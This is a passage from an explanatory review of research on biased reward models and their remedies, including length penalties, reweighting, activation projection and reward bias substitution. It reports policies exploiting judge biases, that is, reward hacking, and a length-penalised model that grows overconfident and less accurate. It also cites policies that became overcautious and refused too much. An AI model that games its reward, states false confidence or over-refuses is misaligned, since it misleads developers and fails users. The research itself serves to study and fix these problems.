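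For length, the edit narrowed the gap between concise and padded maths solutions without reducing accuracy on the concise ones. It helped both the older model, which rewarded padding, and the newer ones, which penalised it, because w·p can have either sign. For hedging, the edited models preferred direct answers where they had originally ranked the answers correctly and hedged answers where they had ranked them wrongly, which is close to ideal. The edit also reduced the preference for answers in certain positions, and accuracy on RewardBench2 did not drop significantly. The edit worked less well for the two high-complexity biases, agreement with the user and model style.

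This remedy takes little compute, but the developer needs access to the model's activations and labelled examples of the feature. A related method, SteerRM, suppresses formatting features found by a sparse autoencoder. Wang and colleagues report that its best gain on RM-Bench's Hard split was 10.3 points, or 13.2 when its developers picked the features using RM-Bench itself. SteerRM nearly matches the gain from reweighting without retraining the reward model, but it requires a sparse autoencoder for the base model.

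### Subtracting length from the score

The simplest remedy needs no access to the judge's internals. A length penalty replaces the score r with

$$r - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where n is the number of tokens and λ is the penalty per hundred tokens. A developer has to choose λ, and a uniform penalty also falls on answers that need to be long. Lamparth and colleagues describe a version for direct preference optimization by Park and colleagues. In one setting on a summarisation task, the penalty lowered the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries from about 56% to 45%. Bu and colleagues instead let the weight on length vary with the prompt. GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy's answers 37% of the time and the ordinary policy's 28% of the time, with the rest ties.

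Huang and colleagues estimate the correction from data by fitting a smooth curve of score against length across many responses, then subtracting it. Lamparth and colleagues tested this method and activation projection on the five reward models from Fein's study. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one.

On AlpacaEval prompts, subtracting the curve cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to different prompts were pooled, as they were for the RewardBench2 correlations with length. Within prompts, where best-of-n operates, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. If prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores, the curve includes this difference between prompts as an effect of length, and subtracting it penalises long answers to every prompt. On maths problems the corrected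 models favoured longer answers instead, perhaps because solutions to hard problems are long and get low scores.

Correcting the judges improved the selected answers for two of the five reward models and worsened them for two, though all the differences were small. On maths, the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Activation projection did better. Its selections beat the original judge's in 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four reward models, but in only 46.2% for the AllenAI model.

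A developer can also add a second judge to catch what the first one misses, as ArtifactReward did for distorted pictures. Averaging several judges doesn't remove a bias they share.

| Remedy | What a developer must know or have in advance | What researchers tested | Policy optimised afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | The feature, and a way to rewrite answers | Agreement with human votes on rewritten pairs | Yes, in a separate study of length |
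| Tie training | Equally good pairs that differ in the feature | Choices between pairs with the correlation reversed | Trains the policy directly, but the tests were choices between pairs |
| Selective ties | A pool of reliable ties and a first trained model | The same kind of choices, for hotels and emojis | As for tie training |
| Reweighting | A benchmark that exposes the bias | RM-Bench and RewardBench2 | No |
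| Activation projection | Labelled examples and access to activations | Matched answers and RewardBench2 | Best-of-64 only |
| Fitted length curve | Scores and lengths for many responses | Reward benchmarks and win rates | Yes, and best-of-64 |
| Length penalty | A value for λ | Length, accuracy, confidence and sycophancy | Yes |

### Why a fixed test can't tell removal from relocation

Lamparth and colleagues argue that a remedy may pass its test and still have replaced one bias with another, which they call reward bias substitution. For example, a policy that stops exploiting length may start exploiting confidence. They prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can rule this out, even if the testers know the true quality of every response.

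A simple case shows why. Suppose the features of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix S, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features with weights c. By the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, optimisation then shifts the average features by Sc/β. Removing the reward's weight on length, c_ℓ, changes the average of any feature j by

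$$\Delta_j = -\frac{S_{j\ell}\,c_\ell}{\beta}$$

where S_jℓ is the covariance between that feature and length in the reference policy's own responses. Let c_ℓ and β both be 0.5, so the change is just −S_jℓ. If length is unrelated to everything else, answers get shorter and nothing else changes. If a policy's longer answers are more hedged, so that confidence and length have a covariance of −0.5, average confidence rises by 0.5. If its longer answers are more accurate, with a covariance of 0.5, accuracy falls by 0.5.

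The judge, the remedy and the benchmark are the same in all three cases, so every benchmark result is the same. The outcome depends on S, which describes the policy. Fixed responses from other sources contain no information about S, so adding benchmark questions or testing more features doesn't help. The theorem shows that one repaired judge can produce a clean success, an improvement with a side effect, a substitution or a plain overcorrection, depending on which of four reference policies is used.

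"Relocated pressure" is a slightly misleading description of this, because the total amount of pressure isn't fixed. In the second case, the bonus for length had been holding confidence down, and removing it let confidence rise. Substitution therefore requires features that are correlated in the policy's own writing.

Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement, although the link between length and endorsement is only an observed association.

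### Shorter, more confident and less accurate

To look for substitution in practice, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the Llama-based Skywork reward model with length penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per hundred tokens, using four random seeds for each penalty. They then had the trained policies answer TriviaQA questions and estimate the probability that each answer was right. They also gave them multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

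| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

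At the highest penalty setting, the policy got far more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence, and its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems and called the penalty a success. Training without a penalty caused none of these problems. Sycophancy showed no clear trend.

The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence of substitution. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growth in the gap between them comes from the fall in accuracy. The size of that fall is uncertain, since the 95% interval for final accuracy is 29% to 52%. The researchers didn't measure whether the policy refused more questions or came to rely more on confidence to earn reward.

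The penalty was also large. Cutting 34 tokens raised the score by 2.7 points, about as much as the reward model added for invented details in Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's tests. This reward model had only a weak preference for length within prompts, and it already gave padded maths solutions lower scores. The researchers fixed the penalty in advance instead of matching it to a measured bias, so it probably did more than cancel the model's preference for length. Hedging takes words, so a large enough penalty will discourage it even if the judge has no other bias to exploit. A smaller penalty, fitted to the judge's measured preference for length, might have done much less harm.

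Miao and colleagues, whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, saw a different side effect when they applied the same kind of penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The policies became overcautious and refused too much, and quality still declined late in training. However, the study didn't compare the refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty.

### What 30 published remedies reported

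Lamparth and colleagues then looked for evidence of substitution in 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Two of those five results come from the researchers' own best-of-64 tests, one of which tested the activation projection that Fein and Lamparth had proposed. Another 12 works reported better results from a policy but didn't track enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the remedy's effect on a policy's quality.

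None of the 30 reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without creating or strengthening another. That is a serious gap, but it doesn't mean the remedies failed. Most of the 12 probably improved their policies overall, and a small increase in confidence might be an acceptable trade-off.

The survey also covers the reweighting method. The reward model that stopped favouring long answers also began to score short refusals above helpful replies. Lamparth and colleagues say this could be an overcorrection or a substitution, and nobody has trained a policy on that reward model to see which responses the policy would produce.

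### Testing the repaired judge on a policy

They recommend optimising a policy against the judge before and after the repair, then comparing the outputs on true quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers should also report the spread of the judge's scores, because a repair that changes the spread has the same effect as changing β. The outcome depends on the policy, so developers should repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model families.

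If quality falls, a developer can try the correction at several lower strengths. If one of them improves quality, the full correction was too large. If none does, the correction has removed something useful.

The best-of-64 test takes little compute compared with the 2,000 GPU-hours for reweighting. It needed about 33,000 responses from a 1-billion-parameter model for 512 AlpacaEval test prompts, and the researchers ran each of their experiments on a single GPU. Best-of-n is a reasonable first check because it draws from the policy's own responses, which contain the correlations that a benchmark lacks. It may miss problems that appear only after longer training.

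Measuring quality is harder. Counting tokens is easy, but testing confidence requires questions with known answers, and testing sycophancy requires a second round in which the user objects. For open-ended writing, a developer with a reliable measure of quality would have little need for a learned judge. The developer can use a second judge instead, but it may share the first one's biases. The researchers' training experiment measured quality by trivia accuracy and tested only one reference policy.

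Fixed tests are still useful for screening. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. Across the ten models, RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the model worked for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. A developer could use a benchmark to discard poor repairs, then run the more demanding test on the rest.

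Even that test covers only the features someone chose to measure. Automated searches for quirks can find more candidates, such as invented quotations or triple spacing, but the developer then has to measure each one in the policy's own output.
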